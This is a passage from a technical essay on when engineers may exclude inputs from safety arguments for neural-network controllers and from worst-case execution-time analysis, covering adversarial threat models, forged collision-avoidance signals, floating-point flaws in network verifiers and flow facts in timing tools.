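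Rajaprakash and colleagues improved the detector by adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its data. Its score rose to 0.54, still worse than always predicting failure. With the other network, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. Adding such data helps if the engineers guess roughly how conditions will change, but someone trying to defeat the detector can choose changes the engineers left out.

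### When to argue an exclusion again

The Ariane inquiry criticised the lack of a written declaration of the inertial unit's limitations. Such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. For a learned controller, the declaration would list the facts each exclusion relies on, and if any of them changed, the exclusion would need to be justified again. For example, replacing the network affects forward reachable sets and any frequencies measured with the old network, and moving to another city affects every claim that something is rare.

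Some changes are unannounced, so engineers also have to count excluded inputs in operation. Bensalem and colleagues recommend feeding monitor records back into the design. If 3.6 excluded inputs an hour are normal and arrive independently, ten or more in one hour should happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. At 364 an hour, ten arrive in under two minutes. In practice, excluded inputs come in bursts, so it makes more sense to count separate incidents. The count also leaves out any excluded inputs that the monitor misses. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats detecting a shift in driving data as a trade-off between fewer false alarms and faster detection.

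A fallback needs a new safety argument if one event can both trigger many alarms and weaken the fallback. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote assistance for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disabled cellular networks. A failure rate for the fallback measured on ordinary days, when few cars need help at once, would have been far too low for these conditions. A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote assistance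 treats each car separately.

Operating experience can also lead a company to add an exclusion. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. The software recognised the hazard and slowed the car but did not stop it, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). While it worked on a full remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and restricted its cars' access to areas where flash floods might occur.

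The new limits exclude floods from the operating conditions, but they don't make the software stop the car at a flooded road. They depend on Waymo predicting where water will rise and keeping its cars away in time. If a road floods unexpectedly while a car is on it, the car still needs software that will stop it before it reaches the water.

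## Exclusions when an attacker chooses the input

An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses to make a controller fail. Floods and power cuts also change which inputs arrive, but nobody arranges them for that purpose. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define the term in much the same way in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whether it looks strange or ordinary.

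Suppose tests of the braking car show that one input in a billion falls outside the verified set X. At 10 inputs a second, such an input would occur by chance about once in three years of continuous driving. An attacker who knows which inputs lie outside X and can send them could produce one in a tenth of a second. The bound on the effect of a distribution shift doesn't help, because an attacker can move all the probability outside X.

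The safety argument then needs a different premise. Let A be the set of inputs that an attacker can get to the controller. Engineers have to show that

A ⊆ X

or that the system catches every input in A that lies outside X. The frequency of an input in ordinary traffic doesn't appear in this condition. Gilmer and colleagues cite an extreme case, a synthetic dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the network misclassified fewer than one random input in 100 million.

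The rarity of errors still gives some protection against a weak attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the network gets one wrong. If the network errs on one input in 1,000, the attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding within ten tries and about a 63% chance within 1,000. A website can limit the number of tries by banning someone after the first failed attempt, but a car's designers can hardly limit how often people put things in front of it.

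### Which reasons survive

An exclusion based on a number format still holds if the attacker has to use that format, because no message can then contain a value larger than the format can represent.

Forged messages can describe motion that is physically impossible for a car. For example, two consecutive messages can report that a gap shrank from 200 m to 5 m in a tenth of a second, which a real gap can't do.

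Invariants have the same weakness. If x is the true state and x̂ the reported one, the next state is

F(x, f(x̂))

and the usual proof assumes that x̂ equals x. At 45 m/s and a true gap of 202.5 m, the braking rule requires the car to brake. If a forged message reports 230 m, the network outputs max(0, 45 − 46) = 0.

Engineers can repair the proof if they know how much the attacker can change. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) prove that a system stays inside a region for every sequence of disturbances below a fixed size and every modelling error within a stated class. The proof doesn't use probabilities, so it holds whether the wind or a saboteur produces the disturbance. In their numerical examples, the certified region was up to 78 times larger than with an older method. The proof still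 excludes disturbances above the limit, so someone has to show that the attacker can't produce one.

Operating conditions only restrict people who agree to follow them, so an attacker can produce the inputs they exclude. A manufacturer can tell customers not to use the braking function on roads with oncoming traffic, but someone who wants to cause a crash can drive the wrong way up a motorway. Similarly, some ACAS Xu analyses assumed that an intruder flies straight at constant speed, but a hostile drone operator can turn. Following ISO 21448 doesn't solve this problem, because the standard doesn't cover deliberate abuse.

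An enforced limit works only if the system applies it after the point of attack. Suppose the radar unit discards speeds above 45 m/s and then sends its readings over the car's internal network. Anyone who can write to that network can add a message that the radar never checked. Discarding or clamping such speeds on the computer that runs the controller closes this gap. Neither method would stop a forged reading within the permitted range, like the faulty radar's 44 m/s. To detect such a reading, the car needs another measurement that the attacker can't also forge.

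### Aircraft that are not there

Airliners already carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which uses radio messages from other aircraft to detect nearby traffic and instruct pilots to take evasive action. In January 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory that lists reliance on untrusted inputs for a security decision among the system's weaknesses. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025), which recorded no exploitation as of February 2025, forged signals can make fake aircraft appear on displays and may trigger unwanted avoidance instructions. Tests revealed the weakness, according to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*.

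A learned controller that used the same messages as TCAS II, which is not a neural network, would be exposed in the same way. Verification wouldn't help much, because a phantom aircraft can have an ordinary speed and course that put it well inside the precondition. The proof then guarantees a suitable response to an encounter that isn't taking place, and that response may be harmful in the real situation. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (2020) concludes that, under certain conditions, an aircraft with the system could be more likely to collide than one without it.

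False alerts can also reach cockpits without an attacker. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about aircraft that were not there. Shepardson (2025), in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Senator Ted Cruz attributed the warnings to tests of anti-drone equipment. The equipment used a frequency close to that of the warning system, and Cruz said the FAA had warned against this, according to Fortune (2025). House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA found the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the agreed requirements. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. If the FAA is right, an operating limit was in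 place, but someone outside the cockpit didn't keep to it.

### The threat model is itself an exclusion

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do. For networks that process images, the usual one starts from a genuine image x and allows any altered image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no pixel changes by more than ε. A proof under this model leaves out every larger change and every change of a different kind. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, a lane marking has brightness 0.9 and the road 0.2. If the camera shifts by one pixel, some pixels at the edge of the marking change by 0.7. That is seven times a limit of 0.1, and few people would notice the difference. A proof about outputs also leaves out how long the network takes, which an attacker can sometimes influence.

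The main argument for such limits is that they make a vague aim checkable. Nobody can write "looks the same to a person" as a formula, but the inequality above is exact. It also supplies the right answer for every altered image, because images that close to x should get the same label as x. Gilmer and colleagues recall that the researchers who proposed the measure in 2014 intended it as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Exact rules also make it possible to disprove a claim. Later tests under the stated rules found that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their developers had reported. A proof is stronger than such tests because it rules out every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

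The main argument against excluding large changes to an input is that attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with the lower quality. Someone who sends spam can design an image from scratch. These attackers only have to preserve the content they want to deliver.

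Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was then the strongest known under the standard rules. Its developers had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, leaving the digit clearly legible, their attack succeeded every time. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, typically after about six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

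Raising ε wouldn't fix this, because the altered images were so far from the originals that an ε large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. No good classifier would then satisfy the property "every image within ε gets the same label". A better precondition has to describe a different set of changes, such as "any background behind this digit", and those sets are harder to write down.

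A certificate also depends on the image it is computed for. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate only measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. A system that computes certificates during operation does so for whatever image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker's change was smaller than the certified distance, the network would have given the original image the same label. If it was larger, the certified label may be wrong. Even a classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for each one, because no input gets a different label.

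Many defences also increase the error rate on unaltered images, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that engineers should assume such a defence makes a system less secure. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, partly disagrees. He thinks how easily attackers can find and repeat an error matters more, and that the right balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This use of probability is legitimate, but it requires the likelihood of an attack, which engineers can't estimate from past traffic data.

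### Attacks that nobody could carry out

A threat model can also give the attacker too much power. The verifier then reports counterexamples that no one could produce, and engineers may retrain a good network to eliminate them or give up on a useful proof.

Gilmer and colleagues discuss the best-known example, a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Altering a sign subtly takes expertise, and the alteration may not work on the network in the car. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise or knowledge of the network, and signs also blow over in the wind. A car that can cope with a missing stop sign is protected whether an attacker or the wind brought it down. A network that resists subtle alterations but misreads ordinary signs more often might well be worse.

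Researchers have a similar dispute about aircraft collision avoidance. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) argues that an earlier analysis of near-collisions caused by forged signals ignored the demanding radio requirements and the way modern aircraft implement the standard. It also cites a study in which realistic attacks caused missed approaches, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions. A safety case that considered only collisions would leave out these harms, which are easier for an attacker to cause.

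An attacker can often change several measurements, but not independently. Malware has to keep working after its writer disguises it, so a combination of file features is irrelevant if no working program has it. But Gilmer and colleagues note that there are a vast number of ways to rewrite a program without changing what it does, and they find it implausible that malware writers would limit themselves to a few small changes in the features a defender measures.

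In the braking car, a constraint of this kind links successive readings. Suppose an attacker can falsify the gap but not the speed. The car's computer rejects any gap that differs by more than 0.5 m from what the previous gap and the speed predict. The car is closing at 45 m/s, takes ten readings a second, and gets a correct first reading at 330 m. The attacker can then increase the error in the reported gap by at most 0.5 m per reading. After 27 more readings, the reported gap is 222 m and the network starts to brake. The true gap is 208.5 m, so the car still brakes before the 202.5 m at which the rule requires it.

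Without the constraint, a verifier would report a single false reading of 230 m as a counterexample. Adding the constraint to the precondition removes this counterexample, and the exclusion is justified because the computer enforces the check after the message arrives. The constraint doesn't make the car safe for the whole approach. The false distance keeps growing while the car slows down, and the network has little margin at very low speeds. The attacker may also have control from the first reading onwards, and then the check has no correct value to compare with.

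### Detectors that the attacker knows about

A detector trained to recognise adversarial inputs can work well on the attacks its developers collected. Gilmer and colleagues explain that its weakness depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to choose a method first, the inputs follow a fixed pattern that the defender can learn. But an attacker who can study the detector first can look for inputs that fool both the network and the detector. Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors this way, although some might still have been useful against attackers who couldn't adapt.

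The earlier calculation used the monitor's miss rate m. A measured m of 1% offers little reassurance here because it's an average over inputs that the attacker didn't choose. If the attacker can find one input that the monitor misses and send it repeatedly, m is effectively 1.

If a monitor checks the precondition itself and accepts exactly the inputs in X, the proof covers every input that passes, even one chosen by an attacker. The box monitor for the Audi network comes close to this, but an attacker could look for an image of a right-hand bend that the monitor accepts and the recogniser misses.

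Keeping certificates secret helps a little. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker can use certificates to decide where to search, because each one marks out a region that contains no input with a different label. They recommend showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model.

Attackers may also want to set off the alarm, for example with a forged closing speed of 50 m/s that makes the fallback brake on a clear motorway. The fallback's failure rate r is measured over ordinary alarms, so it has the same defect as m. Engineers have to show that the fallback is safe in every state where an attacker can trigger it.

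### The program that runs is not the function in the proof

The proofs so far treat the network as a mathematical function, but the car runs a program. Suppose the braking computer rounds its command to the nearest whole number of m/s² before sending it to the brakes. At closing speeds below 0.5 m/s, the network's output is always below 0.5, so the brakes receive a command of zero. The braking rule fails at all those speeds, even though the proof about max(0, v − d/5) is correct.

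Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation, and the result depends on the order in which it adds numbers. Dismissing these errors because they are usually tiny is another argument from rarity, since it assumes that inputs rarely fall where a tiny error changes the outcome.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such inputs using two small image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to settle every case exactly. For 32 images from each of two datasets, they looked for a dimmed version that the verifier only just accepted as safe. They then looked for a permitted change to that version that made the running network give a different label. They repeated this for five ways of computing each network on CPUs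 and GPUs, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that refuted the verifier's claim. The fastest of the five, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of leaving a margin, such as proving safety for ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999. They argue that nothing guarantees the margin is large enough, particularly if an attacker supplied the network. A verifier that over-approximates certified none of their borderline images, but they could fool it too by designing the network themselves. This threat is realistic if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier.

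*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for ordinary networks. Lipschitz-based certification uses a limit L on how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes, and certifies an image if the lead is greater than L·ε. This test is cautious, and Murray checked whether it is cautious enough to allow for rounding errors. A search found no false certificates among the test images for three normally trained networks at the usual values of ε. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With these weights, the certifier, whose code had been formally verified, issued at least 24, 204 and 370 false certificates for the three networks.

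Murray's own certifier requires a larger lead, to allow for the worst rounding error anywhere within ε. It correctly certifies nothing for the altered networks. On four normal image classifiers, it still certifies at least 98.3% of the images that were both certified and correctly classified. On a harder one, the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified falls from 36% to 27.5%. The theory behind the certifier has machine-checked proofs, but the program that implements it does not.

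Murray also describes an attack from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in which the computing environment triggers the bad behavior. A tampered network can behave well where engineers verify it and badly on a machine that adds numbers in a different order or with different precision. Because this can happen on ordinary inputs, no precondition on the input excludes it.

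Verifiers also have faults. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples that the usual searches don't find. Any tool that reports a proof for one of these cases is wrong, and the test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran several tools, with their counterexample searches switched off, on nine problems from the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT both wrongly reported two unsafe networks as safe. In the competition, where its search was on, α,β-CROWN had made no such errors on these problems.

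Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. It gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two of the nine problems within five minutes, both by finding a counterexample. The version of PyRAT with careful rounding settled one.

Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of verifiers state which implementations of a network their results cover. This is difficult because the standard format for exchanging networks doesn't record enough detail about how to compute them, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Researchers have therefore begun to verify the network as a C program. Forcing every machine to compute identically is also possible, but *TAO* (2025) describes the slowdown and engineering work as considerable. Until engineers either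 verify the program or force identical computation, a routine update to the car's chip or mathematics library can change the program that the proof was supposed to cover.

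## How execution-time analysis removes infeasible paths

An update to a chip or library can also change how long a program takes, and a correct braking command can't prevent a collision if it arrives too late. Engineers of time-critical systems therefore compute an upper limit on a program's running time. To keep that limit realistic, they have to exclude paths through the program that no input can take. Since the 1980s, researchers have worked on how to justify excluding them.

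The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a program can take on given hardware, over all possible inputs and starting states. Measurement seldom finds it, because nobody knows which input is slowest and there are too many to try. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) surveys tools that instead compute a bound from the code. A bound is safe if no run can exceed it, and tight if it is not much higher than the WCET. No method can bound every program, since that would solve the halting problem, but programmers of real-time systems limit loops and recursion in advance.

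### Counting blocks instead of paths

A timing analyser divides the program into blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches inside them. It then builds a control-flow graph, with an arrow wherever execution can pass from one block to another.

*From Relevant High-level Properties to WCET Computation Improvement* (Mussot, Bonenfant and colleagues, 2014) uses a short loop as its example. The loop counts i from 0 to 99. Each iteration runs block A if i is less than s, then block B if i is greater than s, where s is a whole number set beforehand. Suppose that A takes 40 processor cycles, B takes 60, and the rest of each iteration takes 10.

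The graph allows four routes through each iteration (A, B, both or neither), which makes 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, paths through the whole loop. No tool could list them all, so the usual method counts how often each block runs. Let n be the number of iterations, and a and b the number of times A and B run. The analyser looks for the counts that maximise the total time

40a + 60b + 10n

subject to n ≤ 100, a ≤ n and b ≤ n. The limit of 100 is the loop bound. The other two constraints come from a rule that execution must leave each block as often as it enters. The test before A runs n times, and each time execution goes either into A or around it, so A can't run more than n times. Because the counts are whole numbers, this is an integer linear program, a standard kind of problem with ready-made solvers. The solution is a = b = n = 100, which gives a bound of 11,000 cycles.

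In many other fields, people solve such problems faster by accepting a nearly optimal solution. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that timing analysis can't do this, because a total slightly below the maximum may also be below the WCET.

No run of this loop takes 11,000 cycles, since i can't be both less than s and greater than s. The graph contains the path anyway, because it records where each branch can lead but not the values that decide between branches. A flow fact is a statement given to the analyser about which paths can run, or how often. Here the flow fact is

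a + b ≤ n

and with this extra constraint the maximum drops to 7,000 cycles, for a run in which B executes every time. Such a run exists if s can be negative. If it can't, the slowest run has s = 0. Neither block runs in the first iteration and B runs in the other 99, which takes 6,940 cycles.

The flow fact still leaves 3¹⁰⁰ paths (about 5 × 10⁴⁷), though only 102 are feasible: one for each s from 0 to 99, one for all negative values and one for all values from 100 up. Yet the bound is at most 1% too high, because an analyser only has to find the infeasible paths that take longer than the slowest real run.

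Exclusions are also hidden in the block times. On a modern processor, the time a block takes depends on what ran before it, for example on whether its instructions are already in the cache, a small fast memory. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that on some processors, an analysis that considers only the slowest way each instruction can execute may miss the slowest run. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, finding an instruction in the cache can let the processor start early on the wrong side of a branch. Undoing that can take longer than fetching the instruction from slower memory would have.

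### The same inequality as fact, assertion or scenario

Suppose an engineer tells the analyser that s is at least 99. Since i never exceeds 99, B can't run, and the bound drops to 5,000 cycles. A run with s = 0 still takes 6,940 cycles, 39% more than that. Whether the system can rely on the lower bound depends on why the engineer added the constraint, and Mussot and colleagues distinguish several kinds of reason.

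Some exclusions follow from what the program's code does (its semantics). One is the exclusion of A together with B, which holds for every input provided neither block changes i or s. If A set s to −1, a loop that started with s = 50 would run both blocks in its first iteration and B in every later one, taking 7,040 cycles, more than the supposed bound of 7,000. A tool can check the code for such changes.

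Other exclusions are assertions about the environment, such as the range of a sensor or that two working modes never coincide. If s comes from a sensor whose readings are never below 99, 5,000 cycles is a bound for the whole system. But the analyser can't verify the sensor's range from the loop's code, so the bound relies on the engineer's assertion. These assertions have the same role as Jackson's statements about the world.

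An engineer can also describe a scenario for which a bound would be useful, without claiming that no other situation occurs. The resulting scenario bound holds only under the stated conditions. If s is at least 99 in motorway driving and lower in town, 5,000 cycles is a bound for the motorway only. Mussot and colleagues warn against trusting such bounds blindly, but find them useful for estimates early in development.

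The analyser solves the same integer program and prints the same number for an assertion and a scenario. Someone who copies the 5,000 into a schedule without its condition is treating a scenario as an assertion.

Mussot and colleagues, some of whom work at the car-parts maker Continental, tried a scenario on code that regulates engine speed. They fixed most of the variables to match one engine state, determined mostly by the engine's speed. Their tool found the branches that could not run in that state and deleted them from the graph. The execution-time bound fell by 6.01%, from 2,529 to 2,377. They add that the new bound may be used only with its scenario, since other branches can run in other engine states.

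Analysis can be split into scenarios without excluding any cases, as long as the scenarios together cover them all. *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program*, by Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues, describes an Airbus program that reads its instructions from one of 256 configuration tables. The engineers analyse each table separately, which takes about 12 hours per table. Each resulting bound holds only for its own table, but together the bounds cover all 256.

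Gustafsson and Ermedahl, in *Experiences from Applying WCET Analysis in Industrial Settings*, report another solution from a study of communication software for cars. For many parts of the code, the bound could be written by hand as a formula in the system's parameters. For the example loop, the time is 6,940 − 20s cycles for any s from 0 to 99. A scheduler that knows s can use the exact figure, so nobody has to exclude any value in that range.

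Gustafsson and Ermedahl also describe a study of a commercial operating system in which the exclusions are harder to defend. A single bound for all parameter values could be far too high for the configurations people actually use, so the researchers assumed "typical" values after consulting the system's designers. They also removed error-handling code, which left much less to analyse. But error-handling code is feasible, since it runs when something has gone wrong. The resulting bounds are scenario bounds for normal operation, and a safety argument would need another bound for the errors.

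### Seven weeks of annotations

Engineers can write flow facts by hand, as annotations that the analyser reads along with the program. Sehlberg, Ermedahl and colleagues did this in *Static WCET Analysis of Real-Time Task-Oriented Code in Vehicle Control Systems* for 13 tasks that control the transmission of Volvo's articulated haulers, a type of heavy dump truck. They used aiT, a commercial analyser. The code contained many pairs of tests like "if x is 0" and "if x is 1", which can't both succeed, but their version of aiT did not detect this.

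The first bounds used only the annotations that aiT needed to produce any result, mainly loop bounds. Adding annotations to exclude infeasible paths, based on a study of the code, lowered the bounds by 5% to 31%. In one 72-line task, three annotations cut the bound from 19.3 to 13.4 microseconds. In the largest task, which had 12,765 lines, 103 extra annotations cut it from 1.83 to 1.45 milliseconds.

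Barkah, Ermedahl and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Automatic Flow Analysis for WCET Calculation* that all the annotations took about seven weeks. The infeasible paths took the most effort. The method does not check the annotations, and Sehlberg and colleagues stress that the bounds are safe only if the annotations are correct. An annotation that is correct for the source code can also be wrong for the compiled program, because a compiler may rearrange the branches. They therefore annotated the compiled program, which is harder to read.

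Airbus had a different problem, the number of annotations it needed. Its program consists largely of small standard pieces of code, some of them copied thousands of times, and each copy needed its own annotation. Souyris and colleagues wrote a generator that takes one description and produces an annotation for every copy. This saves work and avoids slips, but a mistake in the description affects every copy.

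### Running the program on ranges of values

In *Automatic Derivation of Loop Bounds and Infeasible Paths for WCET Analysis*, Gustafsson, Ermedahl and colleagues use abstract execution to find flow facts automatically. Abstract execution runs the program on ranges of values instead of single values, much as interval bound propagation does with a neural network.

Suppose the only known constraint on s is that it lies between 0 and 200. When i reaches 50, the test "i is less than s" can be true or false, so the tool follows both branches. On the branch that runs A, s must lie between 51 and 200. The next test, "i is greater than s", then fails for the whole range, so B can't run. On the other branch, A doesn't run, s lies between 0 and 50, and B may run. The tool repeats this analysis for every iteration and records that A and B never run in the same iteration.

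Each split adds cases, so the tool merges them again at chosen points, such as the end of an iteration. Merging can make a range wider than necessary, and the tool may then miss an infeasible path. This is safe, because a missed infeasible path can only raise the bound.

The result also depends on the input ranges. Gustafsson and colleagues give the example of a program that runs A if x is below 0 and B otherwise, and then C if x is above 2 and D otherwise. The path through A and C is infeasible for any x. If x is known to be above 5, only the path through B and C remains. The code alone rules out A with C, but ruling out A with D and B with D relies on someone's statement that x is above 5.

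Barkah and colleagues tried abstract execution on the same 13 Volvo tasks. For 12 of them, aiT computed the same bounds from the automatically derived flow facts as from the handwritten annotations. The analysis took less than three minutes for each task. It produced no path exclusions for the largest task, which had too many possible states and too many variables whose ranges people would have had to supply.

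People still had to supply ranges for the others. The 12 tasks required 144 annotations about input values, compared with 60 path annotations in the earlier study. Ranges are usually easier to state than facts about paths, but they were not always easy to get right. For example, C initializes many variables to zero, but assuming that such a variable was still zero would have been unsafe if another task could change it. The researchers therefore inspected the code, often with Volvo's engineers.

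Some variables keep their values from one run of a task to the next, and their ranges were generally unknown. Barkah and colleagues start with the initial values, compute which values these variables can have when the task ends, and add them to the possible starting values. They repeat this until no new values appear. The final set is an inductive invariant for the task's memory. This method produced 46 of the value annotations.

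### Asking whether the worst path is possible

Excluding paths one at a time works well if the tool always starts with the longest. In *Replacing Conjectures by Positive Knowledge*, Knoop, Kovács and Zwirchmayr (2015) take the longest path from the integer program and check it by symbolic execution. Symbolic execution follows the path with symbols in place of input values and collects the condition at each branch. A solver then checks whether all the conditions can hold together. If they can't, the tool adds a constraint that excludes the path and solves the integer program again.

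In the paper's example, a loop runs four times and calls either a slow function (10 time units) or a fast one (2 units), depending on an entry in a list. The first worst-case path calls the slow function every time. But the program sets the first entry to a value that leads to the fast function, so this path is infeasible. Excluding it lowers the bound from 54 to 46 units. (The paper prints 55 for the first bound, but its terms add up to 54.) The next worst-case path is feasible, so excluding other paths cannot lower the bound further, and the tool stops.

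An engineer can also stop the process early, when time runs out or the bound drops below the deadline, and the result is still safe. The method resembles narrowing a precondition after each counterexample until the proof succeeds, but it avoids the circularity of that practice because the tool can exclude a path only after proving that no input takes it. The tool therefore has to report the worst path when that path is feasible.

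Continental's engineers go through the same cycle by hand. The tool reports the worst path, an expert looks for incompatible values along it, and the analysis runs again with those values excluded. Each exclusion relies on the expert's knowledge instead of a proof, so it needs a reason that doesn't depend on the path being slow.

A proof that a path is infeasible can also be wrong if the solver's arithmetic differs from the machine's. In *Analysis of path exclusion at the machine code level*, Stein and Martin extended aiT to turn branch conditions into formulas and use a solver to check whether one condition implies another. This lowered the execution-time bounds by about 4% on two avionics programs and by 21.8% on a piece of compression software. Their solver uses integers with no upper limit, for which x > 0 implies x + 1 > 0. In 32-bit signed arithmetic, adding 1 to the largest value can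 produce a negative number, so a path that the solver rules out might still run. Stein and Martin explain how to add this wraparound to the formulas. The Ariane 5 conversion failed for a related reason, because the value was too large for its integer type.

### Machine-checked exclusions in seL4

The strongest evidence for flow facts comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. In *Complete, High-Assurance Determination of Loop Bounds and Infeasible Paths for WCET Analysis*, Sewell, Kam and Heiser reused this proof to analyse execution time. An existing tool had already proved that the compiled program matches the C source, so facts proved about the source can support flow facts about the compiled program without requiring trust in the compiler.

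Their tool found and proved bounds for all 67 loops that needed one. It found 47 using only information from the compiled program. To exclude paths, it takes pieces of the worst path and uses a solver to check whether their conditions can hold together, as Knoop and colleagues do for a whole path. The block times still come from a conventional model of the processor, and one simplification of the control-flow graph is unproven.

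Sewell and colleagues analysed the kernel in two configurations. In the "open" one, programs may use all the kernel's operations, and excluding paths lowered the bound by only 7.45%, from 7.894 to 7.306 million cycles. The "closed" one has restrictions, such as barring programs from creating or deleting kernel objects after start-up, and 239 exclusions lowered its bound by 48.5%, from 375,000 to 193,000 cycles. The first two of the twelve rounds produced nearly all of that improvement.

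Choosing the closed configuration lowered the bound far more than the proofs did, by a factor of 21 before any paths were excluded. The closed figure is a scenario bound, but an integrator can enforce its condition by withholding permissions, because seL4 lets a program perform an operation only if the program holds a permission for it. Even the open figure depends on an exclusion, though of a weaker kind. It leaves out three operations for cancelling messages because they had no satisfactory bound and a later version was expected to make them interruptible.

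One assumption behind these bounds is that no object in memory is larger than 64 KiB. The kernel can handle objects of up to 16 MiB, but clearing one that large takes a long time. Sewell and colleagues proved that once the 64 KiB limit is in force it stays in force, but the kernel doesn't impose it. The first program to run has to do that by dividing memory into small pieces. If it doesn't, the kernel still computes correct results, but its time bounds no longer hold. As with an inductive invariant, someone has to show separately that the system starts in a state that satisfies the limit.

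The same tool also produced vacuous results on two standard test programs, reporting that their loops never ran when in fact the programs run normally. Both programs had a main function that was supposed to return a number but contained no return statement. The tool assumes that programs obey certain rules of C, and under those rules no execution can reach the end of such a function. It therefore treated the main function as never starting and gave the loops a bound of zero. The researchers noticed because a bound of zero is absurd, but a false assumption that lowered a bound by a tenth would have been much harder to spot.

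### Loose bounds and unsafe ones

A bound is loose but still safe when an exclusion is missing, whereas a false exclusion makes it unsafe. If the engineer forgets that A and B can't run together, the system reserves 11,000 cycles for a loop that needs at most 7,000. It may end up with a faster processor than it needs, but it will meet its deadlines. If the engineer wrongly asserts that s is at least 99, the system reserves only 5,000 cycles for a loop that can take 6,940.

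The two mistakes also differ in how easily people notice them. *Beyond loop bounds* (Kirner, Knoop and colleagues, 2010) works through an example in which leaving out two flow facts raises the bound from 653 to 703 time units. An engineer who finds 703 too high has a reason to look for the missing facts. But a bound that is too low looks favourable, so nobody has a reason to question it until a run exceeds it.

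A program can check some annotations while it runs. Kirner and colleagues describe Modula/R, a programming language whose compiler can add such checks. The checks can reveal a false annotation, but the system then needs a way to handle the overrun.

Annotations also have to stay correct when the program changes. Sewell and colleagues left their analysis alone for about five months while other developers altered the kernel, including one patch of more than 500 lines. When they ran it again, it found all the loop bounds but one, which it missed because they had forgotten to adjust a build setting. The tool proves each bound afresh, so the outdated assumption led to a missing result. If the bound had been written by hand, the tool would have accepted the old number.

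### Preconditions that keep their reasons

As in execution-time analysis, a network's precondition can safely admit too many inputs but can't safely leave out real ones. A loose time bound, however, is still usable. With a deadline of 8,000 cycles, the bound of 7,000 is good enough, and the engineer doesn't have to specify anything about s. When a network verifier returns "unknown", the engineer has no number to compare with a deadline and so is more tempted to exclude more inputs.

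One remedy is to prove a weaker property for a wider set of inputs and report both results. The braking rule requires the car to brake from a gap of v²/10, and the network starts braking at 5v. The network is therefore never late at positive closing speeds up to 45 m/s, and it starts at most 60 m too late at speeds up to 60 m/s. Like the 5,000-cycle bound, the first result depends on a condition that excludes some inputs. The second shows how late braking could start if the car exceeds 45 m/s but stays within 60 m/s, and a designer can use it to decide how early another system has to step in. Excluding speeds above 60 m/s would still need a reason.

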